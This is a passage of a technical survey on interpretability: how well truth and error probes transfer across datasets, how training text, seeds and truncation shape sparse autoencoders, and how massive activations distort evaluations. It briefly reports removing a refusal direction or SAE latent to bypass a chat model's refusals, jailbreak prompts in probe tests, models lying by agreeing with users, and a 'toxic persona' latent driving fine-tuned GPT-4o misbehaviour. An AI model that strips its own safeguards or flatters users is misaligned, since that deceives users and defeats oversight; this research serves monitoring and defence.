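An earlier test had more encouraging results. For the blog post *How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024), the researcher mishajw trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, using eight training methods, 18 datasets and ten layers, with 400 questions per probe. The datasets included statements about cities, science questions and product reviews.

The post measures "recovered accuracy", the frozen probe's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on the new dataset, capped at 100%. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of probes had a recovered accuracy above 80%, and the best probe averaged 92.8%.

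This measure is generous, because guessing gets half the answers right when there are two choices. If the refitted probe is 90% accurate, a frozen probe needs only 72% accuracy to recover 80% of that accuracy, although it keeps 22 of the refitted probe's 40 percentage points above chance.

The datasets came from three papers with different prompt formats, and the transfer results clustered by paper, so some of the loss may come from the format rather than different kinds of truth. The method that adjusts for within-class covariance, as S⁻¹u did in the French example, transferred much worse than the difference of means. One reason may be that 400 questions give a noisy estimate of a covariance in thousands of dimensions.

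Later papers disagree about how general these directions are. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on different tasks had little in common and that mixing tasks did not solve the problem. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models have both general and narrow truth directions. In its tests, probes transferred well between most kinds of truth, including logical and ethical truth, but failed on two kinds of lying. Training on all the domains together restored good performance.

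In one of those two cases, the model changed its answers to agree with the user. In the other, the user expected false claims, so a true statement counted as a lie. A perfect detector of true statements would get the second case wrong because the label has changed meaning.

### Probes that predict a model's own mistakes

Most of these datasets supplied the answers along with the questions. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) instead had models write the answers and trained probes to predict which were unreliable. They trained more than 2,000 probes, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using 1,800 examples per probe in the main experiments. The training data ranged from the test dataset's own training split to a single dataset for a different task, such as dialogue summarisation when the test was trivia questions.

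The researchers score a probe by discarding answers in order of predicted uncertainty and tracking how correct the remaining answers are. A score of 1 means the best possible order and 0 means a random one. The table shows results for one of the strongest probes, a small neural network that reads the middle layer. The short answers averaged about two words and the long ones about 38.

| Training data | Llama, short | Llama, long | Gemma, short | Gemma, long |
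|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets (leave-one-out) | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| No probe, only the model's probability for its answer | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.64 | −0.10 |

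The frozen probes remained somewhat useful on short answers, but always did worse there than the model's own probability, which needs no training data. They were close to useless on long answers.

More data of the same kind did not reliably help. In a smaller version of the test on Llama, probes trained on a different task scored 0.30 with the original amount of training data, 0.17 with twice as much, and 0.32 with four times as much. The choice of layer mattered more. On Llama's short answers, a last-layer probe trained and tested on the same dataset scored 0.54, not far below the middle layer's 0.63. When the probes were trained on several datasets for a different task, the last layer scored −0.14 and the middle layer 0.35.

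To see what the frozen probes had missed, the researchers fitted linear models to the activations and correlated their predictions with correctness. A linear model trained on nine other datasets reached a correlation of 0.62 on its training data but −0.07 on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with long answers. A linear model trained on PubMedQA reached 0.35 there, so the activations did contain relevant information. The refitted correlations for the two short-answer datasets were higher, at 0.52 and 0.54.

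Part of that 0.35 could come from the format of the answers. Some PubMedQA answers were just "yes" or "no", and these had low correctness scores. Stacey and colleagues say that separating them from the longer answers was not enough for good performance. The difference could still help a refitted probe somewhat.

### When the scoring method changes the result

The correctness scores came from AlignScore, a model that estimates whether an answer agrees with a reference answer. The researchers also tried GPT-5 as a judge. On PubMedQA, the choice made a large difference for Llama:

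| Labels used for training | Labels used for testing | Same dataset | Leave-one-out | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

The first two rows use the same probes and differ only in the test labels. The leave-one-out probe looks useless with AlignScore labels but almost as good as the refitted probe with GPT-5 labels, while the different-task probe looks worse with GPT-5 labels than with AlignScore labels. These figures come from one dataset. In a repeat with five random seeds on a short-answer dataset, the different-task score had a standard deviation of 0.10, so some of the smaller differences could be noise.

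Long answers are also harder to grade. One of the researchers compared pairs of answers by hand, and the team measured how well each scoring method agreed with those judgments, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Agreement was between 0.80 and 0.94 on two short-answer datasets, but on news summaries it was only 0.32 for AlignScore and 0.52 for GPT-5. Poor labels may therefore explain part of the sharp drop in the probes' performance on long answers.

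### Sparse autoencoder probes under covariate shift

If SAE latents represented concepts, a probe built from them might transfer better than one trained on raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma-2-9B in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They compared logistic regression on raw activations with logistic regression on the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

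The researchers used eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training data. They translated three into another language and changed the names in others, for example by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Two came from an existing collection of harder grammar and logic tests. They tested each probe on 300 of these shifted examples. The SAE probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression, and did worse on average.

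One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. The best single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. It seems to detect an English phrase rather than the idea of a living room.

Even the 0.64 is weak evidence of partial transfer, because a latent described as responding to laboratory equipment scored 0.65 on the same French sentences. The researchers also removed latents whose descriptions looked irrelevant. This raised the AUC by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for another task, much less than the shift had lowered it.

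The comparison above used probes that could combine several latents. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested how well single latents detect whether a question is answerable. They chose latents in a Gemma 2 model using 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. On SQuAD, the best latents were about 80% accurate and linear probes were about 90% accurate.

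Neither the linear probe nor the SAE latents were consistently better on other data. Both did well on equations, where "unanswerable" meant that a variable had no value. A few latents also did well on questions about celebrities, where the linear probe did badly, but the latents did badly on yes/no questions. When the researchers looked again, they found good latents for the yes/no, equation and celebrity questions in an earlier layer, but these were not the ones they had selected using the SQuAD data. An SAE can therefore contain a useful latent that an analyst misses by searching with the wrong examples.

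### A frozen probe that kept its advantage

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) got better results on a simpler problem. Each prompt contained a list of eight entities, each paired with a task, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one entity's task. The pairs changed in every prompt, so the model could not answer from memory. A linear probe predicted the correct task word from the activations at the end of the prompt.

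The researchers used disagreement between the probe and the model as a warning sign:

score = probe confidence, if the probe and the model give the same answer

score = −(probe confidence), if they give different answers

They measured how well this score separated the model's correct answers from its mistakes, and subtracted the AUC of the model's own confidence. They then froze the probes for six models and changed the prompts. Averaging the figures for the six models gives:

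| Test prompts | Gain in AUC over the model's confidence |
|---|---|
| Like the training prompts | 0.120 |
| New entities and tasks | 0.110 |
| New distracting prose | 0.104 |
| New level of interference | 0.086 |
| New words and new prose | 0.074 |
| New level of interference and new prose | 0.073 |

Across the three single changes, the gain averaged 0.100 (95% confidence interval 0.065 to 0.136), and all six models gained under each change. With two changes at once, one model, OLMoE-1B-7B, had a negative gain.

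These gains are measured against a baseline that can also change. If the model's confidence fell from an AUC of 0.80 to 0.60 and the probe's score fell from 0.92 to 0.70, the gain would shrink only from 0.12 to 0.10. Without refitted probes for comparison, the study also can't show how much performance the frozen ones lost. The result for new tasks is the hardest to interpret, because the probe's outputs are limited to a fixed list of task words and the paper doesn't explain how it handles words outside that list.

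### Why some probes transfer and others do not

The task stayed the same despite the changes in the binding study. The model still had to look up a pair in the prompt, and the probe read its activations at the same point. Other successes also involve closely related tests. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe that predicted whether a model would solve a problem transferred well between two sets of mathematics questions.

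*Reasoning Theater* (2026) moved probes between two sets of four-choice questions. For DeepSeek-R1, the frozen probe was 67.77% accurate, compared with 67.78% after further training on 19 of the new questions. This is reassuring, though 19 questions may be too few to show how accurate a fully refitted probe could be.

Training a probe on the same task as the test data does not guarantee a better score. When Stacey and colleagues tested probes on short answers from Llama, training on another question-answering dataset gave a score of 0.26, and training on dialogue summaries gave 0.32. The question-answering dataset was medical, while the test questions covered science, trivia and conversations. Subject and answer length could matter more than whether researchers call both tasks "question answering".

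Varied training data can help probes work on new data. *How Much is Left?* (Cho et al., 2026) tested probes that predict how many more tokens a model will write. Probes trained on natural-language datasets beat a constant guess in 29 of 44 transfers, compared with only 2 of 28 for probes trained on synthetic tasks. Variety doesn't always help, however. Training on nine datasets made almost no difference for long answers when AlignScore supplied the labels.

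Transfer also depends on the model and the layer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applied the same transfer test to three models. The Llama probes kept about 80% of their advantage over always guessing the most common label, while the Qwen and Gemma probes did worse than that guess on average. For a probe of causal direction in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports transfer near chance up to layer 16 but scores of 0.84 and 0.91 at layer 24. A researcher who tested only one model or one layer could easily have drawn the opposite conclusion about whether probes transfer.

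### Who wrote the training text

Researchers call text "on-policy" if the model under study wrote it and "off-policy" if it came from elsewhere. Off-policy text is often easier to collect and label, but a monitor may have to classify the model's own output. A model's activations could differ between reading a false sentence and writing one, particularly if it would never have written the sentence it read.

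Cho and colleagues trained and tested their probes on answers supplied by the datasets. They leave open whether the results extend to answers that a model writes freely, partly because testing this would require a reliable way to grade those answers.

A probe can also use authorship as a shortcut. If people wrote the honest examples in a dataset and a chatbot wrote the dishonest ones, a probe could learn to detect the chatbot's writing. It would then have little signal for telling honest answers from dishonest ones when the same model wrote them all. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) compared probes for machine-written text across 16 datasets and found that their directions were very similar within a benchmark and moderately similar between benchmarks.

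The cue can be as simple as punctuation. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, Kantamneni and colleagues found that the ChatGPT examples more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A latent that mostly fired on punctuation could separate the two with an AUC of 0.82.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) offers some evidence that on-policy text helps, although it trains language models, rather than probes, to interpret activations. Replacing web text with the studied model's own reasoning raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.274 over three training runs of 50 million tokens each. The two sources also differ in subject and style, so the gain may not come from authorship alone.

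*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) uses off-policy emails to detect spam and on-policy responses to detect dishonesty, so the kind of data changes along with the problem. To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers could have two models answer the same questions, grade both sets of answers in the same way and run both through one of the models. They could then train a probe on each set and test both probes on new answers from that model.

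## The data used to train sparse autoencoders

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without labels, but the training text they choose still affects which concepts get a latent. A missing latent is easy to overlook because nobody specified in advance what the SAE should find.

### The training objective

An SAE's training objective, the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, is an average over the activation vectors x from Q:

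L(Q) = average over x from Q of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …) ]

Here x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x, and λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. Some newer designs penalise the number of active latents instead of the sum of their activations, and others (called TopK) allow only a fixed number of active latents per token. All of these designs still average the loss over Q.

If Q mixes web text and chat, the loss splits into two parts:

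L(Q) = (web share) × L(web) + (chat share) × L(chat)

If 1% of the training data is chat and the rest is web text, a latent that helps only on chat can lower the average loss as much as one that helps only on web text only if it reduces the loss on chat by 99 times as much as the other reduces the loss on web text.

### Two concepts competing for one latent

Suppose an SAE has room for one more latent, and the concepts of chemistry and harmful requests both still lack one. Each concept adds a vector of length 1 to the model's activation, the two vectors are orthogonal, and the concepts never occur together. Each time a concept without a latent occurs, it adds 1 to the reconstruction error. If the concept has a latent, the loss is smallest when the latent's activation is 1 − λ/2, where λ is the sparsity coefficient. The total loss, including the sparsity penalty, is then λ − λ²/4, or 0.19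 when λ is 0.2.

The table uses made-up frequencies:

| Training text | Chemistry, per million tokens | Harmful requests, per million tokens | Cost if the latent is for chemistry | Cost if it is for harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 10,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 10,019 |
| Chat | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,190 | 1,950 |

Training on web text favours a chemistry latent, and training on chat favours one for harmful requests. A latent between these two directions would do worse than the better of the two in each row of the table. More web text would still favour the chemistry latent, because the loss per million tokens would stay the same.

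A larger dictionary could help. With a second latent, the loss on web text would fall from 2,000 to 1,919 per million tokens. But that is a reduction of only 81, compared with 8,100 for the chemistry latent, and in a real SAE thousands of other concepts would be candidates for that extra latent.

The length of a concept's vector matters as well as its frequency. If the vector has length a, a latent for the concept reduces the training loss by (a − λ/2)² each time the concept occurs. If harmful requests had a vector of length 10, a latent for them would reduce the total loss by about 9,800 per million tokens of web text. The autoencoder would then use the latent for harmful requests rather than chemistry, even though they are 100 times rarer.

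Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a more general result, assuming that every activation is a sum of a few concept directions from a large fixed set. If concepts are ranked by frequency, a near-optimal dictionary with m latents recovers any concept that is frequent enough relative to the combined frequency of all concepts ranked below the m-th. If frequency falls with the square of rank, the number of concepts guaranteed a latent grows only with √m, so going from 512 to 131,072 latents would multiply that number by 16. Their simulations recovered many more concepts than the theorem guarantees.

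The theorem also requires each concept to occur sometimes without each of the others. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". Similarly, an SAE trained on text where two concepts always occur together can activate fewer latents by using one for both. A probe has a similar problem if every French text is formal, because it cannot separate French from formality.

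### The refusal direction in web text and chat

The effect of training text on an SAE is easier to test with a direction that the SAE ought to find. Chat models have a "refusal direction", which is the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction from the activations makes the model much less likely to refuse.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, looked for this direction in the small model Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained one SAE on the Pile and another on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. They put the Pile texts in the model's chat format, so formatting alone does not explain the differences between the two SAEs.

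The usual measures suggested that the SAEs were fairly similar. The table shows how much of the variation in the activations each one reproduced:

| Training text | Tested on chat | Tested on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% |

The difference was much larger for the refusal direction. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to approximate the direction better than the chat SAE did with one. The chat SAE's most important latent was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The Pile SAE's most important latents were harder to interpret, and one often fired on newlines in text about chemistry.

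The researchers also removed the direction of each SAE's most refusal-like latent from the model's activations and gave the model 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat SAE's latent bypassed refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction, and removing the Pile SAE's latent was less effective. This latent seemed to respond to mentions of harm, such as the word "bomb". Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are much rarer in the Pile than general talk of harm, so a latent for them would be a poor use of the SAE's limited capacity.

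The training text even mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on chat text with Qwen's base model, which has had no chat training, reconstructed the refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the Pile with the chat model. Since this is the second SAE to do well after training on chat text, the first one's result is less likely to be due to chance. But the researchers tested only one small model family and trained one SAE for each combination of model and text.

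### Chat data did not close the gap with probes

Google DeepMind trained the chat-model SAEs in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, with no real conversations. In a 2025 report on negative results with SAEs, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked whether this training data explained why the SAEs did badly at detecting harmful intent.

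The researchers trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets. Some prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's safeguards, and the jailbreaks in the test prompts did not appear in the training prompts. Linear probes on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B were almost perfect on both sets. Single latents from the original SAEs did much worse.

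Retraining the SAEs on chat data and fine-tuning the existing SAEs on it both improved the results, and neither method was clearly better. Fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probes. Adding the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning text made no significant difference. The added prompts should have helped if rarity were the only obstacle, although Smith and colleagues say their set-up may have been too noisy to detect small effects.

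Probes trained on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations also did worse on the new data than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAEs were losing some relevant information. But in a comment on the report, Sam Marks argues that even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly might not give probes that transfer better. For example, harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, in which case no single latent should match it.

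### SAEs for one domain

Some researchers have trained SAEs on a single subject. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, or 50 million tokens. They report that these SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs. Their latents included ones for infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations, while the Gemma Scope latents they list from medical text include ones for the word "often" and for "a" and "an".

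The descriptions in both lists had F1 scores above 0.9. A doctor therefore couldn't tell from the scores which SAE was more useful, because a description such as "the word 'often'" can be accurate even when the latent it describes is unhelpful.

At least part of the gain in explained variance comes from testing the SAE on the kind of text it was trained on, as with the Pile and chat SAEs in the table. Training used 49 million of the 50 million tokens, which left little unseen text for a test. The examples also followed a uniform layout, and repetitive text is easier to reconstruct. A better control would be an SAE trained with the same code on 50 million tokens of general text, since the Gemma Scope SAEs came from another team's training runs.

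Very narrow text may also cause problems, because a large dictionary with few concepts to learn may use its spare latents for odd combinations of them.

*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) describes a compromise in which researchers keep a general SAE and add latents trained on text from the new domain. In a test on United Nations debates, this method gave the best balance between the debates and general web text. Of two alternatives, one lost accuracy on general text and the other adapted less well to the debates. The added latents also resembled the original latents less than the alternatives' latents did, which suggests that they captured something new.

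### Differences that come from chance

Even with identical training text, two SAEs can learn different latents, because training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much the random seed alone affects which latents an SAE learns. They trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired every latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximise the average similarity. They did this twice, once for the directions that rebuild the activation and once for the weights that compute each latent. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

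By this test, two SAEs for Pythia-160M with about 33,000 latents each shared 42% of them. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B with 131,000 latents each shared only 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the others.

Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. The nearest latent in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. The two SAEs differed only in their seed, but if one had been trained on legal text and the other on web pages, a researcher would naturally have attributed the citation latent to the legal text.

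Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs after longer training and less with larger dictionaries. SAEs trained with the sparsity penalty in the formula above overlapped more than TopK SAEs. The latents that fired least often were the least likely to have a match, so chance matters most for the rare concepts that a specialised corpus is supposed to capture.

This variation is separate from both sampling error and conceptual bias. The earlier formula for those errors assumed that an estimate settles on a single value T(Q) as the data grow, but SAE training may have many good solutions. When several fit Q equally well, adding more text from Q doesn't determine which one training finds.

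### Text that the model writes itself

In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) used agreement between seeds to test the model's own output as another source of training text. They argue that web pages and other outside text may include material that a model never learned to handle. An SAE trained on such text might then learn "fake features" that reflect the dataset more than the model.

The researchers avoided outside data by having each model generate text from only the start-of-text token. They collected about 100 million tokens for most models. They then trained two SAEs with different seeds on each corpus and measured how many latents the two SAEs shared. This test compared only the directions that rebuild the activation, so the figures are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose.

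The other corpora in the first comparison were three collections of instructions and answers. The Pythia models had no instruction training, so the researchers expected this text to be unlike the models' training data.

| Model | Own text | Alpaca | Open-Instruct | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 71.5% | 71.4% | 71.3% | 61.1% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 29.1% | 22.3% | 22.1% | 12.8% |

The model's own text gave more stable latents for Pythia-2.8B, but for Pythia-1.4B the difference was clear only with FLAN. Text written by the other Pythia model also gave less agreement than a model's own text, although both models were trained on the same corpus.

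Ordinary web text did better in the second comparison:

| Model | Own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

Sparse autoencoders trained on the model's own text were less stable than those trained on the Pile for all five models, and less stable than those trained on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, for four. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what these models have learned. Each figure comes from a single pair of seeds, so gaps of a percentage point or two could easily be chance.

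SAEs trained on the model's own text also did better on two other tests. In the first, the researchers counted a latent as fake if it fired on more than 10% of randomly generated token sequences. These SAEs had a smaller share of fake latents in five of seven models. The exceptions were the two Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile. In the second test, probes built on these SAEs outperformed probes built on the web-trained ones in 12 of 18 comparisons.

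Agreement between seeds measures whether a result is repeatable, but a repeatable result may not be true of the model. For example, two SAEs could both learn a latent for a phrase because it is very common in their training text.

The text a model generates also has gaps. The texts Gemma 2B generated began with only 0.4% of the tokens in its vocabulary, and the researchers think this limited variety may explain why web text did better. A model may also receive text that it would rarely generate unprompted, such as a user's attempt to get around its safeguards. This gap would matter most for chat models, which the study did not test.

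### How much data an SAE needs

The amount of text is easier to vary than its source. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million activations from web text. They used the strict test of Paulo and Belrose to compare each smaller run with the 500-million run. For two kinds of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that matched was:

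| Activations used | BatchTopK SAE | ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

(BatchTopK limits the average number of active latents across a batch of tokens, and the ReLU SAE uses the penalty in the formula above.)

With only 5 million activations, the small BatchTopK SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as the 500-million run, but almost none of its latents would have passed the matching test. A researcher who checked only reconstruction might therefore conclude that the SAE was nearly fully trained.

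The 28.9% is hard to interpret without knowing how many latents two full runs with different seeds would share. If they shared about 40%, the 50-million run would already have most of the overlap expected from a second full run. The runs actually compared may also have started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the matching latents have the same position in both SAEs, which would be extremely unlikely among thousands of latents if the starting weights were unrelated. With independent seeds, the overlap would probably be lower.

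The runs with less data may also have trained for fewer steps. The researchers report using the same number of training steps for every run, but they also report using each activation only once. With batches of 2,048, 5 million activations are enough for only about 2,400 steps, compared with about 244,000 for the full run.

The study also compared choosing activations at random with repeatedly adding the activation farthest from those already chosen, keeping the number of activations the same. Random choice gave better reconstruction. The second method gave better description scores in 79% of comparisons, but it favoured unusually large activations and raised the average activation size by 29% in the 5-million sample. The second method changes Q even though every activation still comes from the same web text, whereas random choice only makes the sample smaller.

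### Separating the corpus from chance

To find out what a corpus contributes, researchers need several SAEs that differ in controlled ways. The settings, the number of tokens and the length of the texts should stay the same. Suppose that, with different seeds throughout, pairs of SAEs share latents as follows:

| What differs besides the seed | Shared latents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| Sample of text from the same corpus | 37% |
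| Corpus | 25% |

In this made-up case, drawing a new sample lowers the overlap by 3 percentage points, and changing the corpus lowers it by another 12. Someone who saw only the last row might think the change of corpus explains why 75% of latents don't match, but most of the mismatch would remain even if the corpus stayed the same.

If a chat-trained SAE has a refusal latent and a web-trained SAE doesn't, the researcher should check whether the latent appears in several chat-trained runs and is absent from several web-trained ones before attributing the difference to the training data.

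### What SAEs from different corpora share

Peng and colleagues found considerable overlap between SAEs trained on different data. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, using two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. One pair of collections separated datasets built from Wikipedia from all the others. Between 26% and 59% of the SAE directions matched across collections, compared with a median of 1% for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions with the most variance. Concepts common in both collections were more likely to match, as the theory predicts. These figures also need a baseline from SAEs trained on the same collection with different random seeds, since some of the unmatched directions would probably differ between those SAEs as well.

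Counting matched latents can also understate how much two SAEs have in common. Two SAEs might represent the same plane in activation space with pairs of directions at different angles. The latents would not match, but each pair would capture the same information. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for SAEs trained with different seeds. The latents that changed from seed to seed lay in regions of activation space that stayed much the same, and each had little effect on its own. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction.

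That study varied the seed, not the corpus, but some evidence suggests that the same holds across corpora. In the refusal study, the SAE trained on the Pile explained 75% of the variance on chat data, even though it had no good latent for refusal. Ghosh and colleagues also cite earlier work in which SAEs for different language models covered similar spaces.

SAEs trained on web text can even find important features of chat models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers studied versions of GPT-4o that misbehaved in many situations after fine-tuning on narrow examples of bad answers. Using an SAE trained on pretraining text, they found a "toxic persona" latent that activated strongly on quotes from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the model misbehave more, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. Villains are common in books and on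 the web, so an SAE trained on that text is likely to learn features that represent them, but the text would contain far fewer harmful requests addressed to a chatbot.

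## Cutting texts short: truncation, token position and context length

After picking a corpus, analysts must decide how much of each text to use. Many keep only the first few hundred tokens of a document or cut it into short pieces. Others run the whole text through the model and then discard the activations at some positions. All of these choices change the interpretation distribution, even though the corpus stays the same.

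### Why analysts cut texts

One reason researchers cut texts short is that activations take up a lot of storage. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report that the activations of Gemma 2 9B on 8 billion tokens take up about 100 tebibytes at one location in one layer. That is about 14 kilobytes per token, so a text of 100 tokens needs 1.4 megabytes and a text of 900,000 tokens needs more than 12 gigabytes.

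Another reason to cut texts short is speed. Standard attention layers compare each token with every earlier token, so one text of 1,000 tokens requires about 500,000 comparisons, while ten texts of 100 tokens each require about 50,000 in total.

Texts of equal length are also easier to process together. Researchers usually run texts in batches and fill out the shorter ones with meaningless padding tokens. If a batch has seven texts of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, the model processes 8,000 positions, of which only 1,700 hold real text.

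Some of the largest SAE projects have therefore used very short texts. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used sequences of 64 tokens in all their experiments. In one, they trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, none of which came from beyond the 64th token of a sequence. They acknowledge that 64 tokens may be too few to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

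### What a cut removes

Most current language models read from left to right, so later text has no effect on the activations of earlier tokens. If an analyst cuts off the end of a document, the remaining activations are exactly what they would have been anyway. They are accurate, but they come only from early positions. (BERT reads in both directions, so a cut changes its activations too.)

Cutting a document into pieces keeps all the words, but the model processes each piece as a separate text. With pieces of 64 tokens, the 5,000th token of a document becomes the eighth token of its piece and has seven tokens of context instead of 4,999. A latent that fires when a character returns after a long absence couldn't fire for that reason in a 64-token piece, so an analyst who finds no such latent can't tell whether the model tracks absent characters.

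SAE latents seem to carry information from well before the current token. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how long a model's activations stay aligned with a latent's direction after the latent fires. They compared ordinary documents from the Pile with a control made of sentences from different documents. In both models, the alignment faded more slowly in the ordinary documents. Part of the signal therefore depends on the document as a whole, and cutting documents into short pieces would lose it.

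Truncation may do more damage in some parts of the model than in others. Lieberum and colleagues tracked reconstruction error by position. They suggest that MLP layers do a lot of local processing, which needs little context, while attention layers are most useful when there is plenty of earlier text. Gao and colleagues also found later positions harder to reconstruct. An SAE can therefore look better when tested on short texts than on long ones.

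### Labels that stop being true

Analysts who shorten a text usually keep its label. This is fairly safe for a label such as "French", which is normally true of every paragraph, but a label can become false if the evidence for it comes late in the text and is cut. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 texts of 1,000 tokens, each with a short harmful request at a random position. If the analyst keeps only the first 128 tokens of each text, about 870 texts lose the request but keep the label "harmful".

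On the shortened texts, even a perfect detector would have a recall of only about 13%, so the analyst might conclude that the model doesn't represent harmful requests. A probe trained on these texts could fit the other 870 labels only by using something else that distinguishes the harmful texts, such as their subject or layout.

Some properties take a whole conversation to appear. Kramár and colleagues used synthetic conversations that begin harmlessly and become malicious over several turns, and similar ones that stay harmless. Truncating each conversation to its first turn could leave the two groups with much the same text under opposite labels.

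Averaging over a whole text causes a milder form of this problem. If a request occupies the last 20 tokens of a 1,000-token prompt, the first 980 activations cannot reflect it, because the model had not reached it yet. A probe that reads only the last token, whose activation can draw on the entire prompt, avoids this. But the model compresses what it carries forward, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues that pooling can recover information no single position retains. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared several kinds of probe on Llama-3.3-70B and found that last-token probes consistently performed badly, while probes using averages or attention-weighted averages were among the best.

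The simplest remedy is to label texts after cutting them. Analysts can also mark the passage that justifies each label and check how many of those passages remain after the cut.

### Unusual first tokens

Shorter texts also give more weight to the first position, where Gao and colleagues found that activations are generally more than ten times as large as elsewhere. The usual explanation is that a model has to assign its attention to some token even when no earlier one is relevant, and it learns to direct that attention to a token with an extreme activation.

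If the first activation vector is R times as long as each of the others, its share of the total squared length in a text of n tokens is

R² / (R² + n − 1)

If the first token's activation has 10 times the norm of each of the others (R = 10), it accounts for 61% of the total squared norm in a text of 64 tokens and 9% in a text of 1,024. Because an SAE is trained to minimise squared error, much of its training could go towards reconstructing that position. Gao and colleagues prevented this by scaling every activation to the same norm, which reduces the first token's share in the 64-token text to 1.6%. Lieberum and colleagues left out padding and the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text.

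Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how badly these activations can distort an evaluation. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, a single direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. An SAE that captures this direction gets a high score almost regardless of how it handles the rest. If the direction's share of the variance is w, and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, then

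unexplained share of the other variance ≈ reported unexplained share / (1 − w)

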